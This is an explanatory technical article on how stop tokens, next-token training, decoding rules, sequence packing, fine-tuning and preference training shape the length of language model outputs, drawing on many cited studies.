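# What sets the length of language model outputs: next-token training, human preferences and length penalties

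## How does a language model decide when to stop?

A large language model writes text one small unit, called a token, at a time. This procedure doesn't fix the length of the text in advance. The output ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end, or when the surrounding software cuts it off. Some models stop much sooner than others. *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same 300 user prompts, the mean output was 555 tokens for Meta's Llama3-8B and 1,480 for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Each additional token adds to the user's wait and to the cost of the output. Output length depends largely on how the developers trained the model.

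### Tokens and the stop token

A language model generates text in units called *tokens*. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a stretch of whitespace. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which its developers usually build with a compression method called byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the method with the string "abcababc". The most common neighbouring pair is "ab", so replacing it with a new symbol, "d", shortens the string to "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". On a large body of English text, the same procedure turns an alphabet of a hundred or so characters into tens of thousands of tokens. Vocabularies differ between model families, so token counts from a Llama and a Qwen model are only roughly comparable.

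Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through what happens at a single step. The model takes in the text so far and computes one score $z_i$ for each entry in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a short answer on one run and a long one on another.

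A language model's output ends when the model samples the *stop token*, one of the entries in its vocabulary. (In the documents a model first learns from, this token separates one text from the next; in a chat model, an end-of-turn token closes each reply. Some models have both.) The model has no separate mechanism for stopping. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) calls the stop token "just another candidate token", and it gets a score at every position. That score is very low after "The capital of France is", but after "The capital of France is Paris." the stop token competes with likely continuations such as "It", "The" and a new paragraph. Softmax normalizes the scores across the whole vocabulary, so raising the scores of the continuations lowers the probability of stopping, even if the stop token's own score stays the same.

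The mathematical definition of a language model needs the stop token too. In Cotterell, Svete and colleagues' *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2024), a set of lecture notes, the probability of a complete text $y$ of $T$ tokens is

$$p(y) = p(\text{stop} \mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$. In their toy example "The" has probability 0.04 as an opening, "best" has probability 0.13 after it, and the stop token has 0.22 after "The best". The complete text "The best" therefore has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22, or about 0.0011. Leave out the last factor and the result, 0.0052, is the probability that a text *begins* with "The best". So the 0.22 has a plain meaning: of all the texts the model might write with this beginning, it is the fraction that end right here.

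A model built this way is not guaranteed to stop. In another of their examples, the model writes only the letters "a" and "b". After an "a", it writes another "a" with probability 0.7, writes a "b" with probability 0.2, and stops with probability 0.1. After a "b", it can only write another "b". The probabilities at every step are valid, but only a third of runs starting from "a" ever stop.

### From stop probability to length

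The *stop probability* is the probability that the model gives to the stop token at a given position. (For a model with several stop tokens, add them up.) Write $h_t$ for its value at position $t$, averaged over the texts the model might have written by then. An output gets as far as position $t$ only if it failed to stop at every earlier one, which has probability

$$S_t = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{t-1})$$

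and the expected length is the sum of these terms, $S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + \dots$

If the stop probability is the same number $h$ at every position, the expected length is $1/h$ tokens, counting the stop token. Lowering $h$ from 0.005 to 0.0025, a change too small to notice at any one position, doubles the expected length from 200 tokens to 400.

Real stop probabilities are far from constant, though. If the probability were always 0.005, about one output in ten would end within its first 20 tokens, usually in mid-sentence, and one in twenty would run past 600. A constant probability would also make the standard deviation of output length about as large as the mean. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of 300 prompts from Qwen3-32B and found that the standard deviation was typically around 15% of the mean. For one prompt, with answers averaging 1,946 tokens, the stop probability stayed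 near zero for most of the answer and then rose to nearly 1 over roughly 350 tokens. They explain that a response is a chain of segments, such as sentences, list items or reasoning steps, and that the model has a realistic chance of stopping only between segments. They estimate that a response to a typical prompt has about 47 effectively independent chances to stop.

If the stop probability climbs steeply at the end of an answer, halving it at every token would add some tokens but come nowhere near doubling the answer's length. The $1/h$ rule is therefore reliable for whether a change makes answers longer or shorter, but only a rough guide to how much.

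The stop probability depends on the text so far, including the prompt, so a request for a two-line summary and a request for a proof lead to different endings. There is also evidence that models carry some information about the ending long before they reach it. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple linear readout to the internal state of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The readout estimated the length of the coming answer from the state at the end of the prompt, before any of the answer was written. On ordinary questions, its error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. A second readout estimated at each token how much was left. When a Qwen model working on school mathematics wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction, this estimate rose by 73 tokens on average. It hardly moved at comparable positions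 elsewhere.

Merzouk and colleagues also pushed a Llama model's internal state along the direction the readout had found. This changed the mean output length from 227 tokens to 155 or 283, depending on which way they pushed. They note that this doesn't show that the undisturbed model uses the estimate, and they did not try pushing in a random direction for comparison. An older result suggests that the length information might come from learning to predict a stop token. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained to predict a stop token with otherwise identical networks that were not, and only the former kept track of length in their internal states.

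Some newer models, called diffusion models, refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing token by token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a case in which one settled on a length of at most 55 tokens in its first pass, before it had settled on the words. The final answer had 50 tokens. Everything below is about models that write token by token, which are still the usual kind.

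### The training stages that can move it

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage can change the stop probability.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of existing text. A loss penalises it for giving the actual next token a low probability. Where a document ends, the next token is the separator, so the model learns about endings the same way it learns spelling. The result is a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as having "knowledge without behavior".

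*Supervised fine-tuning* continues next-token training on example prompts and replies. Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, notes that developers may leave the prompt out of the loss so that training concentrates on the reply. It matters a good deal whether the loss includes the stop token, which marks the end of the reply. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) compared versions of a system that writes medical reports. Versions that weren't trained on the stop token gave it little probability where the reference report ended, while in versions that were, its probability peaked sharply there.

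*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer that a person or another model judged better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which developers use these pairs to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. A KL penalty usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting distribution. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. In both methods, the labels compare whole answers and don't specify where either answer should have ended.

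*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the judge with a check that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's developers chose RLVR because every prompt in their training set had such a check and they wanted to avoid the noise of a reward model. They used a variant of GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training and go straight from fine-tuning to RLVR. It also notes that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. For length, this means that RLVR has to work with the range of lengths the model already produces.

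### The answer and the reasoning before it

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning, before the final answer, and the two end separately. In the format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the chain of thought is a separate message with its own end marker, which comes before the next message begins, as a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, shows. Once the final answer is complete, the reasoning can be deleted from the conversation with a function described in the documentation for *harmony utils*, part of vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

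Training affects the length of the reasoning and the length of the visible answer differently. People who compare two replies normally see the visible answers, so their preference for long or short text affects the length of those answers. A program that checks a sum checks only the result, whether the reasoning took fifty tokens or five thousand. A single figure for "output length" can hide one part getting longer while the other gets shorter. The Mellum 2 developers trained two separate models, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, with a separate reinforcement learning run for each.

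### Who bears the cost of a token

Shi and colleagues note that generating the output accounts for most of the delay and most of the energy in running a model. The delay and energy use do not by themselves push the model to be brief, because training adjusts a model only through the quantity that the training formula computes, and that quantity does not include the operator's electricity bill. The bill can influence the developers, who may pick shorter examples or abandon a version whose answers ramble. It affects the model directly during training only if someone writes it into the reward.

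Some developers penalize long responses during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the stages after pretraining, includes an RLHF stage with a length penalty. When a response exceeds a set length and its reward model score is positive, the penalty reduces the score linearly. Negative scores don't change.

A training stage can change output length through a term in its formula that favours stopping sooner or later, or as a side effect if it has no such term. Side effects can be large. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model supplies a target probability for every token. The student was a base model that ended its texts with the document separator, while the teacher was a chat model that ended its own with an end-of-turn token. The teacher therefore gave a low probability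 to the student's stop token, and training made that token rarer. The student's probability of stopping at the end of an answer fell from about 0.8 to almost zero. Its answers grew towards the limit of 7,168 tokens, often repeating themselves long after reaching the right result, although the formula contained no term for length.

Adding the teacher's token to the list of tokens that halt generation did not help, because the student almost never produced it. When Yang and colleagues changed the formula to treat the two tokens as one action, most of the excess length disappeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. In a fourth family, K2-Horizon, the correction did not prevent answers from a student taken straight from pretraining from growing to the length limit again late in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

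## Does next-token training reward short text or long text?

Next-token training rewards neither short nor long text. It teaches a model to stop about as often as its training texts stopped at the same point, so the length of its outputs follows the length of those texts. Most of the well-known errors that seem to contradict this come from imperfect learning or from the rule that picks the tokens. For example, some translation models gave their highest probability to an empty translation, and other models have repeated one phrase until the software cut them off.

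### The loss at the end of a text

For a training document $y$ of $T$ tokens, the next-token loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \; - \; \log p(\text{stop} \mid y)$$

This is the negative logarithm of the probability of the complete text. Each term is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

A longer document adds more terms to the sum, which can look like a charge for length. But the model writes nothing at this stage. It reads the document up to some point, assigns probabilities to the next token, and then reads the real next token, whatever it predicted. The number of terms depends only on the document, and no change to the model can reduce it. (This assumes that the model sees the document whole, which packing into fixed-length sequences doesn't always allow.)

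Now take a point that many training texts share, and let $q$ be the fraction of them that end there. If the model's stop probability at that point is $h$, the average loss from the choice between stopping and going on is

$$\ell(h) = -q\log h - (1-q)\log(1-h)$$

The loss from predicting the next word when the text continues is a separate term that doesn't depend on $h$. The formula has its minimum at $h = q$. If half of the texts end at this point, a stop probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693. Stop probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both give 1.204, so here stopping too often raises the loss by the same amount as stopping too rarely.

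For other values of $q$ the curve is lopsided, but its minimum stays at $q$ because the training updates cancel on average when $h = q$. A text that ends at the point raises the stop token's score in proportion to $1-h$, and a text that goes on lowers it in proportion to $h$. Suppose one text in 50 ends there and the stop probability is 0.02. The text that ends raises the score by 0.98 units, and the other 49 lower it by 0.02 units each, which also totals 0.98.

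Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, illustrate the result with two training sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." The stop probability should be one half after "boy", drop sharply after the comma, and rise again after "girl." They found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) after further training on Wikipedia articles. Its stop probability jumped at full stops and fell back when the text continued.

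If a model has the right stop probability after every possible beginning, random samples from it will have the same spread of lengths as the training texts. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, checked this for translation between English and three other languages. They drew random samples without adjusting the probabilities and compared them with human translations of sentences kept out of training. The lengths agreed reasonably well. With beam search, then the standard method in translation, the same models usually produced shorter output.

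### Why the most probable text is often short

Beam search looks for the most probable text instead of sampling one. It extends several partial outputs side by side and keeps only the most probable few at each step, a number called the beam width. Searching for the most probable text favours short texts, even if every stop probability in the model is correct.

Suppose the model gives stopping a probability of 1% at some point in the text, and the most probable alternative is a continuation of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability of that whole continuation is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027, so stopping is more than 370 times as probable. A perfect search for the most probable output would therefore stop. Sampling would stop there only 1% of the time. The other 99% is spread over a vast number of continuations, each improbable on its own.

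Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that was certain to find the most probable translation. Adding a token can never raise the probability of a text, so the search could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, which Stahlberg and Byrne took as a serious failure of the model. Beam search with a width of 10 never produced an empty translation, but only because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

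Eikema and Aziz attribute more of the problem to searching for the most probable output, which can still be very rare. When they drew 1,000 samples for each held-out sentence, between 7% and 29% of the sentences, depending on the language pair, had at least one empty translation. Those sentences had 1.2 empty translations on average.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfectly trained model would have this problem if its training data contained a little noise. Its example is a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, where a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. A bad text becomes the most probable output once that fraction exceeds $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion were bad, sampling would produce a bad abstract once in a trillion times, but a perfect search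 for the most probable text would return a bad one every time.

They also ran an exact search on Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The figures were 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on full replies. When plain LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer. This fits the explanation, because a question with one right answer has fewer likely responses to divide the probability among.

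Translation researchers had known for some time that a more thorough search gave shorter output. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that a Russian–English system produced 90% of the correct length at a beam width of 10 and only 31% at a width of 1,000, where 37.3% of its translations were empty. The usual remedy was to change the score by which the search ranked its candidates. If $s$ is the logarithm of a text's probability and $m$ its length, the simplest correction ranks texts by $s/m$. Google's translation system used a gentler version, with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

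$$s' = s \cdot \frac{(5+1)^\alpha}{(5+m)^\alpha}$$

The correction in Google's formula is called a "length penalty", which is confusing because it favours long texts, whereas a length penalty in training favours short ones. Log probabilities are negative, so dividing them by a larger number brings them closer to zero. In the example above, stopping now has a score of −4.6 and the 100-token continuation has −10.5. Dividing by length leaves the first at −4.6, since the stop token is its only token, and moves the second to about −0.1, so the long text scores higher. Murray and Chiang preferred to add a fixed reward for each word, which brought the Russian–English output at a width of 1,000 back to 102% of the correct length.

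Chat models normally sample their replies, so these search failures are now uncommon. They are little help in predicting how long a sampled answer will be.

### Errors in learning when to stop

Stahlberg and Byrne were partly right about the models, however. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every empty sentence from their German–English training data, so the correct probability of an empty translation was zero. Their model gave it a probability of about 0.00008, roughly 4,000 times that of the least likely word in the same position.

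Shi, Xiao and Knight traced part of the problem of empty translations to the stop token. A model has to make this token very probable at the end of a sentence and very improbable everywhere else, but it represents the token by the same list of numbers at every position. Training that raises the token's probability at common sentence lengths therefore raises it a little at other lengths too. When they introduced a separate stop token for each sentence length, the share of empty translations under a very wide beam search fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also exempted the new stop tokens from label smoothing, so the drop may not be due to the separate tokens alone.

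Label smoothing, a common change to the loss, trains a model to leave some probability, here 10%, for tokens other than the correct one. It made the problem worse, mainly by lowering the probability of good translations. The log probability of a good 20-word translation fell from about −8.0 to −10.2, while that of the empty translation fell only from −8.9 to −9.4, so the empty one became the more likely of the two. But even without label smoothing, 43% of the translations were empty, so it can't be the whole explanation.

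The ordinary loss does little to remove such small errors. A stop probability of 0.0001 at a point where no training text ends adds only about 0.0001 to the loss there. An error of that size would almost never cut off a short translation, but if it occurred at every token of a long text, almost 10% of outputs would break off within 1,000 tokens.

Kulikov, Eremeev and Cho (2021), in *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, proposed a measure of excess probability on short texts. They took a correct translation, cut it off at each position $t$ in turn, and checked whether the cut version was more probable than the full one:

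$$p(\text{stop} \mid y_{<t}) \; > \; \prod_{t'=t}^{|y|} p(y_{t'} \mid y_{<t'})$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the full translation, including its stop token. The *oversmoothing rate*, the share of positions at which this holds, was between 34% and 56% in the models they tested. They continued training with an additional term that penalised these cases, which lowered the rate to between 3% and 17%. Perplexity, a standard measure calculated from the next-token loss, hardly changed. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ considerably in how much probability they give to stopping in the wrong place.

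But a high oversmoothing rate doesn't mean that sampled translations are too short. The measure compares the probability of stopping with that of one particular continuation, not of all continuations together. The 1% stop probability in the earlier example would count as oversmoothing even if exactly 1% of the training texts ended at that point. The additional term improved translations only at beam widths much larger than people normally used.

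Larger errors are possible when a task needs more text than any training example contained. No training text extends past the longest example, so the loss does not directly constrain the stop probability beyond that point. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* tested this with SCAN, an artificial task in which a model turns instructions such as "walk left twice" into lists of actions. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned from examples with up to 40 actions and then had to produce longer lists. It got none of them exactly right when it chose where to stop. It got 97% right when the researchers blocked the stop token and cut the output at the correct length, which shows that it could produce the actions but had been stopping too early.

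Learning to predict a stop token also affected the content of long outputs. In one SCAN test, the researchers trained an older type of network on lists of up to 22 actions, then tested it on longer lists, supplying the correct length. It got 18% right when trained with a stop token and 61% when trained without one. On a bracket-matching task with strings ten times as long as those in training, networks with a stop token scored 60% to 68%, and networks without one scored 86% to 98%. The researchers think networks trained with a stop token learn to track length in a way that breaks down beyond the lengths seen in training. But they found no consistent difference in German–English translation. These small networks each learned a single task, so the results may not carry over to large models, whose training texts cover a far wider range of lengths.

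### Outputs that never end

The rule for choosing tokens can also make outputs too long. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose that at the end of every sentence, a model gives a 20% probability to stopping and 30% to starting another sentence with "The". Sampled outputs would average five sentences, but greedy decoding would pick "The" every time and never stop.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that several common rules share this weakness. They first showed that plain sampling is safe in networks whose internal values stay within fixed bounds, as the usual designs ensure. In such a network the stop probability never falls below some positive number $\xi$. The chance of still writing after $t$ tokens is then at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks towards zero. (The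 toy model from Cotterell and colleagues that could write "b" forever had a stop probability of exactly zero after a "b", which softmax cannot produce.)

Many decoding rules, however, discard improbable tokens before choosing the next one. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If the stop token never ranks high enough to be kept, the output can't end. Welleck and colleagues built a network that ranks the stop token last at every step. Its output always ends when every token can be sampled, but never ends under any rule that discards at least the lowest-ranked token.

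Greedy decoding can also keep a real model from ending its text. Welleck and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages by greedy decoding. After 500 tokens, 37.9% of the continuations had not ended. In a similar experiment, Choi and colleagues found that 27% of greedy outputs ran past 1,000 tokens, but none did when they sampled each token from the two most probable ones. They used the same model with both methods, so greedy decoding caused the difference.

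Welleck and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-2 whose stop probability could only rise as the text went on. All of its outputs ended within the limit, but its perplexity worsened from 20.9 to 27.3. Choi and colleagues suspect that the constraint raised the perplexity. Real texts have many points where they could have ended, and the stop probability has to fall again after each one.

Imperfect learning can also contribute to endless output. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that write a chain of thought before answering. They counted an output as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter student model looped in 30% of its greedy outputs, while the larger teacher model whose outputs it learned from looped in 4%. Both models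 used the same decoding rule, so the gap must come from what the student failed to learn.

They describe one way this can happen. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step in a proof with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. If the student can't tell the correct step from four others that look similar, it will spread the 0.7 evenly over all five, giving each 0.14. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is now its most probable move. With greedy decoding, the student restates the fact, ends up in much the same situation, and restates it again.

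Raising the *temperature*, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even, removed most of the loops. But the student's answers remained longer than the teacher's because the student still gave too little probability to the steps that made progress.

Newer models still get stuck in loops. Weidmann and Roush (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, worked on reducing loops in models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, and *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes models that repeat a short phrase until they reach the output cap. But in a writing test of six models in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), loops were rare when the models could end their texts naturally.

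### When the training texts are short

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) make a seemingly opposite claim in *The Devil is in the EOS*, that next-token training biases models towards stopping. Their image-description models typically wrote about ten words. They attribute this brevity to the stop token, which appears in every training caption. Further training that only lowered the stop probability lengthened the descriptions to between 21 and 39 words. The longer descriptions contained more correct detail and, as the researchers expected, more invented detail.

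The experiment is good evidence that the stop probability was keeping the descriptions short, but it doesn't show that the loss favours short text. A long caption also contains exactly one stop token. The stop token comes after every ten words in ten-word captions and after every hundred in hundred-word captions. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva point out that these models had learned from short captions. They also cite a 2024 study by Yue and colleagues in which models that had learned from longer captions tended to go on for too long.

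Next-token training produced short captions only because the captions in the data were short, and longer training captions would fix this. The transformer that stopped too early on SCAN had learned nothing reliable about when to end outputs longer than those in its training data, and better decoding would not have fixed that. A different decoding rule was enough to fix GPT-2's endless greedy outputs. Empty translations required a small learning error or a little noise in the data, together with a search thorough enough to find them.

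## What do batches, packed sequences and separator tokens do to output length?

Batching and packing arrange the training texts into blocks of a fixed size. This sets the amount of compute in a training step before the model predicts anything, so neither one penalizes length. But they do affect which endings the model is trained on, and how much of the preceding text it can use to predict them. In pretraining, this probably has little effect on when the model stops. In supervised fine-tuning, a mistake in preparing the data can leave a model unable to stop at all.

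### From documents to a batch

Developers turn each document into tokens and add a separator at its end. They then join all the documents into one stream and cut it into windows of equal length, regardless of where documents begin and end. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common practice. Developers could instead give each document its own window and fill the rest with padding tokens, but this wastes computation because most documents are much shorter than the window.

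A batch is the set of windows that the model processes before each update. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta began training its largest Llama 3 model with windows of 4,096 tokens and batches of 4 million tokens. Meta later raised these to 8,192 tokens and 16 million tokens, so each batch held 2,048 windows. The hardware can process all the positions in a window in parallel because the training text already supplies every token.

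An 8,192-token training window takes about the same computation whether it holds ten short documents or part of a novel. Suppose that 300 tokens into an 800-token document, the model gives the separator a probability of 90%. The other 500 tokens are still in the window, and the model still has to predict each one. The bad guess raises the loss at that position and doesn't reduce the computation.

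### What the separators teach

An 800-token document takes up 801 positions with its separator, so an 8,192-token window holds about ten such documents. Separators make up only 0.12% of the prediction targets, but a batch of 2,048 windows still contains about 21,000 of them. The separator would be about 160 times as common as the average entry in Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Documents vary widely in length. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports median document lengths of 244 tokens for C4, a collection of web pages; 5,056 for a collection of converted PDFs; and 77,297 for a collection of books. Without its chapter headings, *Moby-Dick* has 283,267 tokens, fills 35 windows and contributes only one separator, at the end. Short documents therefore give the model far more examples of endings per token than long ones do.

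When separators make up 0.12% of training tokens, the model learns to give them a higher probability where documents can end and a lower one elsewhere. Suppose each 800-token document has 40 sentences and could plausibly end after any of them. A model that gave the separator the same 0.12% probability at every token would have a total loss of about 7.7 per document from the choice between stopping and going on. Giving it a probability of 1 in 40 at the end of each sentence, and almost zero elsewhere, would reduce that loss to about 4.7. Spread over 801 tokens, the saving is less than 0.004 per token, which is barely visible in the average loss, but training still pushes the model towards this pattern because the separators always come at the ends of sentences.

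If a base model writes a separator and the software keeps sampling, the output may continue with an unrelated text. In the training stream, the token after a separator is usually the first token of another document, so the model also learns to start a new document there. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model can still attend to the previous document while processing the next one. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), a paper on a small Romanian model, lists practice at crossing story boundaries as an advantage of packing.

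The surrounding software ends the output. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, the documentation of a small training project, explains that a model loaded with a common Hugging Face library stops on the tokens listed in its generation settings. The tokenizer's files also list a stop token, but that entry doesn't control generation, and it can stop matching the generation settings if someone edits only one of them.

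### Cutting documents at window edges

With 800-token documents, nearly every window edge falls inside a document, so the software cuts about one document in ten. The separator for a cut document then falls in the next window, with less text before it. If the cut comes after 700 tokens, the model has to predict the separator from the last 100. For *Moby-Dick*, the final window contains only the last 4,739 tokens of the book. The model can learn from it what the closing pages of a novel look like, but not that this novel is more than 280,000 tokens long.

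The model still learns a sensible stop probability from the loss in this situation, but that probability is now the fraction of endings among all texts that look the same from the cut onwards. The prediction is less precise because the model has less context.

Ding and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how the harm from a missing beginning can fade. A coin toss sets the first token to 0 or 1, and each later token repeats it with a fixed probability above one half. A model trained without the first token makes worse predictions at first, but the disadvantage shrinks towards zero as more tokens arrive. By analogy, a cut should harm predictions of a separator 20 tokens later more than predictions of one 2,000 tokens later.

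Their remedy, *best-fit packing*, cuts only documents longer than a window. It then places the pieces from longest to shortest, each in the fullest window that still has room for it. In their illustration, the window holds 8 tokens and the documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3. Joining and cutting them in that order splits three of the five. Best-fit packing splits only the first, into 8 and 6. It uses the same number of windows, four, which hold 8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3 tokens, with one position left for padding.

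The method also adds very few windows on real data. On a large web collection with 8,192-token windows, it added 411 to about 65 million. Models trained this way did better at reading comprehension and at following the text in the prompt, and they invented fewer details that contradicted it. These results are good evidence that cutting documents harms coherence, but they don't measure output length.

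Current practice is mixed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes joining and cutting as the standard approach for pretraining and for midtraining, the next stage, which uses higher-quality data. The developers switched to best-fit packing only when they extended the window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. That last stage used 50 billion of the 7-billion-parameter model's roughly 6 trillion training tokens, or less than 1%. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's developers use best-fit packing for a coding model because random cuts kept models from learning the strict formats needed to call external tools.

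### Losing the end of a document

Some packing methods discard whatever doesn't fit. *Improving Continual Pre-training Through Seamless Data Packing* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that packs short pieces into bins slightly larger than the window and discards the excess. If this removes a document's last tokens, it also removes the document's separator. The paper reports that the discarded share is negligible when the bin size is set well.

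Cutting off the end of a training document doesn't by itself teach the model to write longer. The document really did continue up to the cut, so the model learns nothing false from it. If the cuts fall at random, the model can still learn how likely a document is to stop at each point, but it has fewer endings to learn from. Similarly, when patients leave a medical study early, researchers can still estimate the risk of death in each year from the patients who remain, as long as the reasons for leaving have nothing to do with the illness.

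A fixed limit is more harmful. If the software drops everything after the first 1,000 tokens of every text, the model gets no training data beyond that point. The small transformer that had to produce long SCAN lists had the same problem.

Another method pads instead of dropping. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) splits only overlong documents, combines the pieces, and fills the remaining space in each window with extra copies of the stop token. If the loss counts these copies, the model learns that a stop token often follows another stop token. This could make the model less likely to start a new document after a separator, but it would learn little from the copies about when to write the first stop token.

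### Hiding neighbouring documents

In an ordinary packed window, the tenth document comes after nine unrelated ones, and the model can use all of them in its predictions. Developers can prevent this with a mask. The model computes a score for how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, and the mask adds

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \text{ and both positions are in the same document} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

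A score of minus infinity becomes an attention weight of zero, so the model processes each document as if it were alone in the window. An ordinary mask has only the condition $j \le i$, which keeps the model from attending to later tokens.

The mask leaves all the separators in the targets. It could help the model predict them by removing distractions, and it makes training more like normal use, where a prompt doesn't usually follow unrelated documents. But randomly chosen neighbours carry almost no information about where the current document will end, so a model can learn to ignore them even without the mask. This fits Meta's experience with Llama 3, which used such a mask throughout. Its developers found that the mask had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but was important in later training on very long windows.

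Other developers leave the mask out of the main stage of training. According to Freeburg, DeepSeek-V3 was trained this way, and Olmo 3's training scripts turned the mask on only for the long-window stage. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that masking gave the best perplexity and benchmark scores of the packing methods they compared. They think this may be partly because masking shortens the text the model works with. In their data, fewer than 1% of the masked contexts reached the 8,192-token limit. The mask limits what the model can read but doesn't change where the documents end.

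Masking can reduce the compute needed for a window, since the model compares fewer pairs of positions, but applying the mask can take more time than it saves. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) reports that training ran 4% slower with its fastest version of the mask. With masking, the compute needed depends on where the real documents end, and the model can't reduce it by predicting a separator early.

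### End-of-turn tokens and example replies

A chat model needs to end a reply without ending the conversation, so supervised fine-tuning usually introduces an end-of-turn token. Llama 3's chat format uses some special tokens to mark who is writing each message and others to mark when the turn passes between the user and the model.

The Olmo 3 developers tested what happens if such tokens appear earlier, in midtraining. The base model began to write them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. When the developers used ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. They attribute the fall mainly to the stray tokens, which disrupted the program that extracted the answers. They introduced the special tokens in fine-tuning instead.

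In fine-tuning, the model learns how long a reply should be from the examples. The final replies in Llama 3's fine-tuning examples averaged 310 tokens overall, 173 for exam-like questions, 375 for code, and 741 for tasks with very long prompts. If the loss covers only the final reply, the end-of-turn token is about one target in 311. As in pretraining, random samples from a well-trained model should be about as long as the examples for similar prompts. The closest experimental parallel is Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva's image-description models, which learned to write ten-word captions from short examples.

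Developers can use this to control length. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used example summaries to train models to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI's researchers had limited these summaries to 48 tokens, or up to 53 tokens in the vocabulary Huang and colleagues used, so the models saw no summary longer than this at this stage.

Fine-tuning examples can also come from a model. For many of Llama 3's prompts, Meta sampled 10 to 30 replies from an earlier version of the model and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. If the reward model tends to score long replies higher, fine-tuning will teach the new model to write long replies.

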